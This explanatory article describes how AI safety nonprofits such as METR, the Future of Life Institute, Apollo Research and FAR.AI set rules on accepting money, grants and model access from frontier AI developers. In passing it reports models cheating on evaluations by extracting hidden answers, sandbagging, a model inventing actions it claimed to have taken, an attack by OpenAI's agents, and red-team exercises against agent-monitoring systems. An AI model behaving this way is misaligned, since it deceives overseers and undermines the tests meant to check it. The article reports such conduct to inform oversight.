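# Policies of AI safety nonprofits on accepting money from frontier AI developers

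## Kinds of money and support that frontier developers offer

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A small field of nonprofits tests these models, studies their risks or campaigns for rules on them. Andrew Freedman, head of the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that a few dozen organizations worldwide do the testing (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Developers may offer these nonprofits contracts, grants or free use of models, and each nonprofit has to decide which of these it can accept from a company whose conduct it examines. No law yet requires developers to admit outside evaluators, so the two sides agree on access, pay and publication between themselves.

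### Why the nonprofits and the developers deal with each other

A third-party evaluator is an organization outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. Typically it gives a model questions or scenarios and analyses the responses, which may reveal dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking, or bad behaviour, such as lying. The results are most useful before a model is released, while the developer can still add safeguards or postpone the release. At that stage, only the developer has the model.

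Evaluators also need access to model versions that are never sold. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside teams early versions of its models and copies with fewer safeguards. Some teams could also see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which may help testers spot a model that underperforms on purpose. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the nonprofit METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks of AI agents working inside the companies.

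Outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their results less rigorous, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Some evaluators now want to test models during training, which would make them depend even more on the developer's cooperation. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluator Apollo Research, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that public release "is just no longer the important barrier for harm". Testing can also be expensive. The same article puts the price of one unpublished software flaw, which a team may need for a realistic hacking test, at $50,000 to $100,000.

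Developers want expertise and confirmation. OpenAI writes that outside assessors protect it from blind spots and from merely confirming its own views. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained it for harmful purposes to estimate the worst a malicious user could do with it. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the method, and OpenAI changed parts of it on their advice. Outside confirmation is also politically useful. In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

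AI safety nonprofits and frontier developers hire from the same labour market and have other ties that a rule about money doesn't remove. Beth Barnes, founder of the evaluator METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR's members include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", and Barnes wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that fundraising limits METR's recruiting, especially given what AI companies now pay. METR has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that people on one of its evaluations had close personal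 relationships with company employees.

### The pilots of 2022 and 2023

The first arrangements were loose. Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. She set up the ARC Evals team inside the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit. The team worked with OpenAI on GPT-4 and with Anthropic on Claude, and became a separate organization, METR, in December 2023.

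The companies gave early access and compute credits, which are prepaid use of their models. The access had large gaps. The team could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on particular tasks) and never had the version that OpenAI finally released, which could take in longer texts and solve problems better.

Some people nevertheless came to think of METR as the companies' auditor. In about May 2024, METR wrote that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude, and that its work had been informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations. The team had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had neither a right nor a duty to share its findings outside the companies. Nobody had formally expected the findings to affect a release. METR added that it would welcome formal arrangements with firm commitments on access.

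Others were still waiting for a first arrangement. A member of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, wrote in the discussion under *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that without a government mandate, it was up to each company to arrange such testing. METR's position had changed a good deal by October 2026, when six of its staff had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. An outsider who works inside a developer for an extended period, with access close to an employee's, is usually called an embedded evaluator.

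### Forms of support

In a **paid engagement**, a developer commissions and pays for work such as an evaluation, a benchmark or consulting. OpenAI, for instance, funded the nonprofit Epoch AI's creation of FrontierMath, a test made of expert-level mathematics problems, according to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). The developer chooses the supplier, agrees the scope with it, and receives the work and usually some control over the results. Contract excerpts published by OpenAI treat the assessor's results as confidential and require the company's written approval before publication. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and says that payment never depends on the outcome. A contract gives the supplier some security until the job ends, but the developer can then hire someone else, which matters a great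 deal to an evaluator with few possible customers.

A **developer grant** is money that a developer, or a foundation tied to it, gives without buying a specific service. The developer decides whether to give and how much, though it can let others choose the final recipients. In February 2026 OpenAI promised $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a research fund created and overseen by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. This brought the fund to more than £27 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, so OpenAI's share is roughly a fifth. The institute selects projects through its existing process, which OpenAI says its contribution does not influence. A developer can hardly recover a grant once the recipient has spent it, so its leverage comes from being able to refuse the next one without giving a reason.

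A grant from a **developer's foundation** formally comes from a separate body, but the degree of separation varies. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that controls OpenAI, as WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) explains. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. The foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth around $130 billion according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), and Bret Taylor chairs both organizations. In 2024 the foundation gave $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems more capable than people. Its grants that year totaled about $7.6 million, and it planned to give at least $1 billion in 2026 across health, jobs, AI safety and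 other fields.

The OpenAI Foundation decides who gets this money and can give it with few conditions. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 nonprofits, which did not have to use any particular AI tool. The recipients were community services, arts organizations and local news outlets, so the terms are weak evidence of what a safety group would get. The foundation can end a programme, as any funder can, and because its wealth depends on its stake in OpenAI, a fall in the company's value would leave it with less to give.

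**In-kind support** is help other than money, chiefly free model use and access to unreleased models. Developers measure model use in tokens, which are short fragments of text. METR acknowledges "significant free tokens" from companies whose money it refuses. Individual researchers can also seek access. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited them to apply to try the company's next models before release. The developer alone decides whom to admit, and it mainly expects secrecy in return. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

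Access to models and products is probably the easiest support to withdraw, since a developer can close an account or shorten a test immediately. NPR reports that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for SecureBio to test OpenAI's Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies.

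An **employee donation** is a gift from a person who works at a frontier developer, often funded by the company's shares. The employee decides whether to give and can stop at any time, and the company has no formal role. The nonprofit owes nothing in return, although it may hesitate to criticize a project that its donors work on. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to such gifts as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now declines any gift made by an employee of a frontier company or at an employee's direction.

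Finally, some nonprofits receive money from **funders who own shares in developers** but don't work for one. A nonprofit that depends on these funders is indirectly exposed to the companies it studies, because part of its donors' wealth is invested in them. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* credits with $150 million since 2019. METR lists the fund's recommendations among its sources of donations. The funder makes the funding decision, and the recipient owes the developer nothing. The money can end if the funder chooses to stop giving or if the shares lose value.

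This last form may grow quickly. Alexander Berger, chief executive of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock-market listings. His figure comes from a model, and no donor has committed the money. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, discusses this projection alongside Coefficient's $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company. She argues that outside scrutiny of the developers is coming to depend on their market value.

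### Evaluators, research groups and advocacy groups

A $1 million gift from a developer raises different concerns for different kinds of organization. Evaluators such as METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research publish findings about the donor's products, so a gift might lead them to soften those findings. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University asks what happens to an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Freedman warns in the same article that evaluators who rely on large developers for revenue could start approving whatever they see. Another team with the same access can repeat a test, which is at least a partial remedy.

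Research groups develop safety methods or collect data, and much of their work does not judge any company. A developer's money could still draw them towards the problems the developer wants solved, even if every paper they publish is honest. When OpenAI announced its gift to The Alignment Project, it said that outside teams can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap". A grant for topics that the developer picks would put that freedom at risk, and outsiders would struggle to prove the effect because nobody can examine the studies a group chose not to do.

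Advocacy and policy groups try to change the rules that govern frontier developers. Fathom, for example, helped draft language for a bill in the US Congress that provides for independent organizations to verify the safety of AI systems. A group that takes developer money might press for rules that suit the donor or keep quiet about a measure the donor opposes, and silence is even harder to trace to a gift. Even if the money didn't change the group's views, it could give opponents a reason to dismiss a sound proposal. Epoch AI does not lobby or advocate a stance on AI policy, according to its *Support us* page.

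Many organizations belong to more than one of these kinds. METR tests models, studies how to test them, and helped propose the safety policies that most major developers have since adopted. Redwood is a research group, but it acted as an evaluator when it investigated OpenAI's agents. A policy on developer money may therefore suit one part of such an organization's work but be too loose for another.

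### Three positions

Some organizations refuse developers' money, including METR, which does accept free tokens and access. Others, including FAR.AI and Apollo Research, take the money within limits they set themselves. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work. Still others want the money to pass through a third party. Anthropic says it favours this in the long term, through pooled or government funds, but it currently pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for embedded evaluators.

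## Organizations that refuse developer money, and their reasons

METR and the Future of Life Institute refuse money from frontier developers. METR tests the developers' models and needs their cooperation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, takes positions on AI policy and gives grants to other groups, and it can do most of this without any company's help. Their rules differ in whose money they exclude and what they still allow.

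### METR's rule

As of late 2026, METR writes that it "has not accepted funding from AI companies". This describes its past funding and does not commit it to refusing such money in the future. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a standing rule that the organization takes no compensation for its risk assessments or model evaluations. METR also declines gifts from employees of frontier companies.

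METR does substantial unpaid work. It lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, had no company involvement. METR also reviews the risk reports that developers write about their own systems, and its *Updates* page has four reviews of Anthropic's reports in 2026.

METR does accept in-kind support. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it model access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. The tokens therefore cover some of METR's ordinary running costs as well as tests of the companies' own models. METR can't pay salaries with tokens. If a company stopped providing them, METR could use its donors' money to pay for public models, but it couldn't buy access to unreleased ones.

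METR does not sell its expertise to the companies it assesses, but it does accept public money. The UK's AI Security Institute is one of its funders, and the European AI Office pays it for technical help with assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. METR describes the European contract as a small part of its income.

In addition to its funding rule, METR has a conflict-of-interest policy for its assessments of companies, which commits it to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in each assessment's report. Some of these conflicts don't involve METR's own income, so a rule about its funding wouldn't cover them. For example, Beth Barnes, METR's founder, owned OpenAI shares from her time at the company. Barnes wrote that she would have sold them sooner, but that OpenAI offered only occasional chances to sell. The company also didn't let her donate the shares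 or give them to another employee. In September 2021, while still unable to sell, she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80 percent of her OpenAI equity.

METR's June 2026 report on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol shows disclosure in practice. OpenAI paid nothing for the work, but its communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR (2026) disclosed this requirement in an opening note, along with the non-disclosure agreement it worked under. Both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and the review did not lead METR to change its conclusions or tone. METR still told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that they should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

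### The Future of Life Institute's wider rule

The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page rules out donations from "Big Tech, or from companies seeking to build artificial general intelligence". Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. The page names Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as examples and extends the rule to any other AI company. The institute also refuses funding from any government.

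The Future of Life Institute recently added the government clause to its published text. An earlier version of its *Finances* page, with spending figures for 2024, had the rule on companies but named none of them and did not mention governments. The institute may have turned down government money before it added the clause.

The institute doesn't explain why its refusal is so broad, but an advocacy group has reason to go further than an evaluator. An evaluator's main conflict of interest is with the few companies whose models it tests. An advocacy group asks for laws, and a law on advanced AI can also affect large technology companies that sell chips or computing power to the developers. If the group took money from one of those companies, its position on the law would be as open to suspicion as if a developer had paid.

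Public agencies use METR's findings, and an agency that has to judge a risk generally wants an accurate measurement. An advocacy group, by contrast, is trying to persuade governments, and it might hesitate to attack a ministry's bill if that ministry had given it a large grant. A grant from a foreign government would give opponents an easy way to dismiss the group, however sound its proposals were.

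The Future of Life Institute's last reason is practical. In 2021 the programmer Vitalik Buterin gave it a large unconditional donation, part of which became an endowment. The institute's *Frequently asked questions* page says that its operating budget comes from this endowment. The institute also doesn't need to test unreleased models. A broad rule against developer money is therefore much easier for it to follow than it would be for a new evaluator with no reserves.

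This rule covers donations from companies but doesn't mention donations from their owners. Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, has donated to the institute and has sat on its board since its founding. According to the institute, he shares in its decisions and follows the same conflict-of-interest rules as the other four directors, and no other donor influences its positions.

AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier developers, was launched in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI takes no cash from frontier companies or their executives but accepts API credits. This policy appears to allow gifts from the companies' other employees, which METR refuses.

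| Organization | Refuses | Accepts | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Money from AI companies; pay for risk assessments; gifts from frontier-company employees | Free tokens and model access; government money | No company money so far; it was once open to some employee gifts |
| Future of Life Institute | Donations from Big Tech and from any AI company; all government money | Donations from individuals | Company rule on the page with 2024 figures; government clause on the page with 2025 figures |
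| AVERI | Cash from frontier companies and their executives | API credits | Launched in January 2026 |

### The argument for refusing

METR gives two reasons for its rule. In METR's *Why donate?*, it credits "a wide range of independent donors" with keeping its evaluations independent and trustworthy. It also writes that independent funding has been crucial to its ability to pursue the research directions it finds most promising. The Future of Life Institute similarly writes that Buterin's gift lets it pursue its mission "without compromise". Both organizations are addressing possible supporters here, and neither describes how company money would do the damage. The fuller argument has four steps:

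1. A paid evaluator usually wants another contract from the same customer, and an unwelcome finding could cost it that contract.
2. This worry can sway an evaluator's judgment even if nobody there intends to please the customer.
3. Outsiders can't examine the private models and discussions behind a report, so they can't tell whether such a bias affected it.
4. Outsiders can more easily check whether an organization takes company money at all. A flat refusal should therefore reassure them more than a promise to behave well.

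As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer hires an evaluator once a year for $1 million. The developer renews the contract with a probability of 90 percent after a mild report and 60 percent after a harsh one, and never returns if it doesn't renew. An evaluator that always writes mild reports can expect 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9 further contracts on average. If it writes one harsh report now and only mild ones afterwards, it can expect 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. The harsh report therefore costs the evaluator an average of three future contracts, or $3 million, which is three times its fee for the report.

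The result depends on how much a harsh report lowers the chance that the developer renews. If it made no difference, the evaluator would lose no money by being honest. Some developers may come close to this, since a company that wants to find faults in its model has a reason to keep the people who find them. Dropping a well-known critic could also embarrass the company. An evaluator with many customers could accept the loss of one, and might even win business through a reputation for toughness. But there are only a few frontier developers, and they all have an interest in how outsiders describe their models.

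METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful case for assessing the claim about unintended bias. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of about 11 hours. When METR counted the same attempts as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

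METR published all three estimates and considered none of them robust. An evaluator could have published only one and given a respectable reason for its choice. If it favored the number its customer preferred, perhaps without noticing, every sentence in the report could still be true. The case doesn't prove that payment causes this bias, but it shows that evaluators have ample opportunity for it.

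Outsiders would have had trouble detecting it. OpenAI gave METR the model's raw chain of thought, a special version of the model that METR calls "railfree", and other non-public information. A second team could repeat the analysis only if OpenAI gave it the same access.

The claim that a flat rule is easier to verify is mostly right. Apollo Research, an evaluator that charges developers, refuses pay that depends on the outcome of its work and recuses anyone with a financial interest in the company under evaluation. To check these promises, an outsider would have to read the contracts and know what each employee owns. The Future of Life Institute's rule is simpler to test because a single payment from an AI company would break it. The institute publishes its annual US tax return, and an outside accounting firm audits its financial statements.

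A flat rule still requires some trust. METR applies the same confidentiality levels to information about its funding and its relationships with AI companies as it does to unreleased models. It also receives money through pooled funds, which combine gifts from many people, so an outsider may not be able to trace each gift to its source. The advantage of the rule is that nobody has to decide whether a particular contract was too large or its terms too generous to the developer.

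METR's experience also shows that an evaluator that refuses developers' money can still have a reason to be lenient with them. METR took no pay for its assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, but reported that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected some of its judgment calls, including how hard it resisted their redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

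### Contracts, grants and gifts

All four steps apply to a repeat contract. The pressure is strongest when one developer supplies a large share of the evaluator's revenue and could easily hire a competitor instead. A ban on outcome-dependent pay, like Apollo's, keeps the fee for the current job from depending on the results, but the developer can still choose not to hire the evaluator again.

A one-off developer grant creates less pressure, provided both sides expect it to be the last. A recipient that hopes for a second grant is in much the same position as a contractor who hopes for renewal, and may be worse off, because a contract specifies what the customer is buying, while a grant can come with unspoken expectations. Apollo accepts contracts but refuses miscellaneous grants and investments from the organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Its rule makes sense if money with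 no defined purpose is harder to monitor than a fee for defined work.

Shortly after the Future of Life Institute was founded, Elon Musk gave it money for a programme of academic grants in AI safety. The institute now names his company, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), among those whose donations it refuses, so the gift evidently did not secure its lasting deference. This is weak evidence about developer grants in general, because Musk made the gift years before he founded the company.

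An unconditional gift that the donor can't take back largely removes the fear of losing money. Buterin could disapprove of everything the institute publishes and it would still have its endowment. In principle, a frontier developer could give an evaluator the same security by donating enough to support it for decades and keeping no say in how the money was spent. The evaluator's staff might still feel grateful, and outsiders might still suspect them of it, but an honest report would no longer put anyone's salary at risk.

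METR and the institute would have to turn down such a gift under their present rules, since both consider who is giving and not the terms. The repeat-contract argument doesn't justify going that far. A better justification is that if a rule made an exception for gifts without conditions, outsiders would have to check for private conditions. That seems a good enough reason for an organization that can raise money elsewhere, but it is less convincing for one that would otherwise have to close.

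METR's free tokens resemble a repeat contract more than a gift, because a company can stop supplying them at any time. METR can reasonably answer that tokens are replaceable and don't fund salaries. On a strict reading of the argument, METR would still have to buy the tokens it uses for everyday research and engineering, and could accept free ones only for tests that need a developer's private models.

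### Who pays for the work instead

The main objection to refusing developer money is that somebody else has to pay for a service to very rich companies. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, where one METR employee and one from Redwood Research also worked for three weeks and found new weaknesses. A company would normally expect to pay a security firm for work like this.

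METR's donors pay most of the cost. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in new commitments, partly for risk assessments and for evaluating monitoring systems. Taxpayers contribute through the AI Security Institute. When METR assessed the four companies' internal agents, it prepared a private report for each company as well as the public one, and the companies paid for none of them. Apollo holds that evaluators should generally receive a fair market price, which would shift this cost to the companies that benefit. Donors could then fund more research that no company would buy.

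METR argues that donors also pay for its freedom to choose what it studies. For example, it could evaluate the DeepSeek and Qwen models without a developer commissioning the work. METR's reports also give the public information that a private consultant would share only with the client. These are good reasons for donors to fund published findings and work that no customer would pay for. They are much weaker reasons to fund advice that mainly benefits a developer by helping it fix its own systems, since the developer could easily pay for that itself.

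The objection will become stronger as audits become routine. On July 6, 2026, Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed a law that applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From January 1, 2028, they must commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. AVERI endorsed the bill, according to MINT Research, even though it takes no cash from these companies. Donors could hardly fund such audits for every large developer every year, and it is hard to see why they should. Paid auditors will probably do most of this work, so the organizations that refuse developer money could investigate questions the audits don't cover.

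## Organizations that accept developer money within limits, and their reasons

Apollo Research and FAR.AI both charge frontier developers for their work and publish rules meant to keep the fees from influencing their findings. Apollo doesn't limit how much it earns from developers, but it restricts the form the money can take. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in 2022, limits the amount. The Youth AI Safety Institute accepts donations from developers, and a few other groups have rules that are older, vaguer or hard to determine.

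### Apollo Research's norms

Apollo wants evaluation to become an ordinary professional service, modeled on "larger, well-established industries". Under its November 2025 norms, it therefore generally asks whoever commissions an evaluation to pay a fair market price. Apollo describes this as its approach for now and says other ways of paying may become promising once the field matures.

Apollo Research has four rules that limit what it accepts. Three of them ban outcome-dependent pay, ban grants or investments from the companies it evaluates, and require staff with a financial interest to recuse themselves. An employee who owned OpenAI shares would stay off an evaluation of an OpenAI model, but could presumably work on one of Google's. Recusal can't address an interest that everyone at Apollo shares, such as winning the next contract.

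Apollo's fourth rule is to decline work that would misrepresent its research or results. For example, Apollo could turn down a contract if the developer asked for ten tests but insisted on the right to announce only those its model passes. The rule is less useful when the problem appears after Apollo has accepted the work, because a developer usually decides what to quote from a report after reading the results.

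Apollo's norms don't include a right to publish. Every new project starts at Apollo's strictest level of secrecy, and staff have to justify any wider release. Apollo does this because it worries that some findings could help people misuse AI, which is a fair concern for a group that studies how models deceive their overseers. But this default would also benefit a developer that disliked a finding.

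The norms also set no limit on the share of Apollo's income that may come from developers, or from any one of them. According to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, the organization ran evaluations for all the major AI companies in 2025. Having several customers makes losing one less damaging, but there are few such companies, and Apollo would struggle if it fell out with most of them.

### Apollo's change from nonprofit to company

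Apollo is no longer a nonprofit. It began as a project under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and manages money for a project. On January 20, 2026, two months after publishing the norms, it announced that it was leaving the sponsor and becoming a public benefit corporation.

Apollo Research (2026) gave three reasons. First, demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly, and it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet that demand. Second, it thought safety research and tools were far behind what the risks require, and that a proper response would take a much larger organization. Third, it expected the safety of frontier AI to become a large market, which it wanted to help shape. All three are reasons to grow, and Apollo did not argue that a company would judge developers more independently than a nonprofit would.

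The new company raised a seed round, the first substantial investment in a start-up, to pay for product development. The investment firm 50Y led the round, joined by Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, Common Metal, SAIF, Ocean Investment, Progress Fund and the individuals Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas and Bryan Johnson. None of these investors is a frontier developer, so the round is consistent with Apollo's ban on investments from companies it evaluates. Donors still pay for part of Apollo's governance work and some of its research.

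Investors normally expect a return, and Apollo has tried to protect its mission from that pressure by reserving the third and sixth board seats for "mission directors". These directors are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The board had three seats at the time of the announcement, so mission directors would hold a third of the seats both then and after an expansion to six. If the board decides by simple majority, the other directors can outvote them.

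Donors to the nonprofit had paid for much of the earlier work, so Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property that the company wanted, and the company bought it from the nonprofit at that value. Apollo did not state the price in its announcement. A sale at an independent valuation at least addresses the worry that investors would get the results of charitable work for free. Apollo had not yet decided exactly what would happen to the nonprofit, but said the nonprofit's remaining money would go to purposes in line with its mission, such as building up the field of evaluations.

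The change creates a conflict that the four rules don't clearly cover. Apollo has set up a separate product team that makes Watcher, a tool for monitoring AI coding agents. It is first looking for customers among the companies that lead in developing or using such agents, and frontier developers are obvious candidates. A developer could then buy both an evaluation and Watcher from Apollo. A product sale isn't a grant or an investment, and its price doesn't depend on an evaluation's outcome. But an evaluator that hopes to sell a company software for years has more to lose from a harsh report than its evaluation fee. Apollo could close this gap by refusing to sell Watcher to companies it evaluates, or by publishing what each of them buys.

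### FAR.AI's consulting policy

FAR.AI remains a nonprofit and sets out its rules on a page called *We are committed to transparency*. It will consult for frontier AI developers, governments, standards bodies and other nonprofits, but its leadership must approve each engagement as fitting the mission.

FAR.AI charges for-profit developers market rates "where practical", so that its donors don't subsidize private companies. Governments, standards bodies and nonprofits may get discounts or free help. Charging market rates should also rule out inflated fees, which would in effect be gifts. However, so few organizations buy or sell this kind of testing that there may be no well-established rate to compare a fee with.

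FAR.AI caps money from for-profit AI developers at 10 percent of its total annual revenue. The cap also covers money from charities that act on a developer's behalf, so a company can't avoid it by donating through its charitable arm. It is less clear how FAR.AI would treat the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI rather than simply acting on its behalf.

FAR.AI keeps the right to publish insights from its paid work as long as they don't reveal confidential information, and says it has turned down contracts that restricted this right. It may hold back a result to prevent harm, for example until a developer has fixed a security flaw, but not to protect a company from competitive damage.

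FAR.AI may sign non-disclosure agreements and give the client ownership of the work, so it often can't comment on its tests of unreleased models. It refuses any agreement that might limit its freedom to comment on released models. A client could still keep an embarrassing result about an unreleased model private, and FAR.AI might have to repeat the test after release before it could discuss the problem.

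FAR.AI promises to publish the fraction of its revenue that comes from consulting for developers, which lets outsiders check whether it stays within its cap. It also promises to make clear in each publication whether paid work informed it, which helps readers judge that publication.

The cap deserves a closer look because it affects more than the amount a developer can pay. Let D be revenue from developers and O all other revenue. The rule requires

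D ≤ 0.10 × (D + O)

Because developer money can make up at most 10% of FAR.AI's total revenue, FAR.AI can take up to one dollar from developers for every nine it raises elsewhere. If it raises $9 million elsewhere, it can take $1 million from developers, for a total of $10 million. If a $2.7 million drop in donations reduces the other revenue to $6.3 million, the limit on developer money falls to $700,000 and the total to $7 million. FAR.AI would then have to give up $300,000 in developer fees as well.

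Under this rule, developer money can't replace lost donations. This protects FAR.AI when a developer would have the most influence over it, because an organization that has just lost a major donor will find it hard to refuse a large contract. But the rule also makes a bad year for donations slightly worse.

The limit may also be hard to apply because FAR.AI doesn't know its total revenue until the year ends. A contract that looked safe in January could break the limit if a donor withdrew in October. Multi-year gifts also complicate the calculation. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the organization obtained more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. If $30 million counted as revenue in a single year, with no other donations, the limit would be about $3.3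 million. If FAR.AI spread the same money evenly over three years, the limit would be about $1.1 million a year. Averaging over several years would make the limit more stable.

FAR.AI's 10 percent cap applies to the organization as a whole. One developer could supply the entire 10 percent, and a small team could get almost all its funding from that developer's contracts. The people writing the reports would then depend on one customer even though FAR.AI as a whole did not. A second limit on the share of any team's budget that one developer may pay would address this.

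### Rules at other groups

GovAI, which researches how governments and companies should manage AI, "does not currently accept donations from for-profit organisations", according to its *Conflict of Interest* page. The page is undated and still describes a temporary sponsorship by the charity Effective Ventures, so the rule may have changed. The rule covers donations and does not mention contracts.

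GovAI's recusal rule is broader than Apollo's because it isn't limited to financial interests. People with a moderate or strong conflict stay out of the decision, and those with a strong one also refrain from giving opinions that might influence it. GovAI had good reason for the broader rule, since a ban on company donations would not have addressed its founder Allan Dafoe's connection to DeepMind. He was head of long-term AI strategy and governance there while chairing GovAI's advisory board.

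Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, said in a fundraising appeal for $11 million that earned revenue made up about 20 percent of its funding and that it wanted to build this into a sustainable business. It didn't say how much of that revenue came from developers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used its software, but so have evaluators, universities and the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. Transluce has also done contract work for the EU's AI Office. If all the earned revenue came from developers, their share of Transluce's funding would be about twice what FAR.AI allows.

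Transluce sets no limit on developer money in its appeal, which asks for donations to subsidize public-interest work that commercial incentives would discourage. It also helped write AEF-1, a standard for the minimum access, transparency and independence needed for outside evaluations. Its test of OpenAI's o3 before release is a small piece of evidence about its independence. Transluce found that the model persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken for users, and published the finding in a report that drew press coverage.

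Redwood Research's position is harder to establish. Its *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* states that it advises companies including Google DeepMind and Anthropic on the risks of misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, but not whether they pay for the advice. Redwood still criticizes the companies in public. A recent post on its blog questions whether Google DeepMind deliberately trains its models on their chains of thought, a practice that could make this reasoning less useful for catching bad behaviour.

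METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) disclosed that Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents as a contractor for METR. He was therefore working for an organization that refuses company money, whatever Redwood's own policy may be. It is unclear whether SecureBio charges for evaluations such as its test of OpenAI's Astra.

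Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that technology companies helped found, takes almost the opposite approach to Apollo. Its *Transparency and Governance* states that its main corporate funding is charitable contributions for general running costs, which donors can't earmark for a project or give in return for a service.

Each approach guards against a different kind of influence. A company can't use an unrestricted gift to choose Partnership on AI's projects, but it can decide not to give again if it dislikes the organization's general direction. A contract lets the company choose the work, but sets a definite end to both sides' obligations. For an evaluator, Apollo's use of contracts seems better, since outsiders can at least ask whether it did the work it was hired to do. Unrestricted gifts suit an organization that brings companies and their critics together and doesn't grade anyone's product.

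### The Youth AI Safety Institute

The Youth AI Safety Institute accepts grants from developers even though it grades AI products. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates films, apps and other media for families, launched the institute on May 5, 2026. It tests the AI products that children and teenagers use, publishes the results for parents and sets safety standards for companies. Duffy (2026) reported for CNN, in *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools*, that the institute started with a budget of $20 million a year.

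Common Sense Media (2026) confirmed that Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation are among the funders. It lists them with Pinterest as "industry-related", separately from philanthropic funders such as the Walton Family Foundation. The lists give no amounts, so readers can't tell what share of the budget developers supply.

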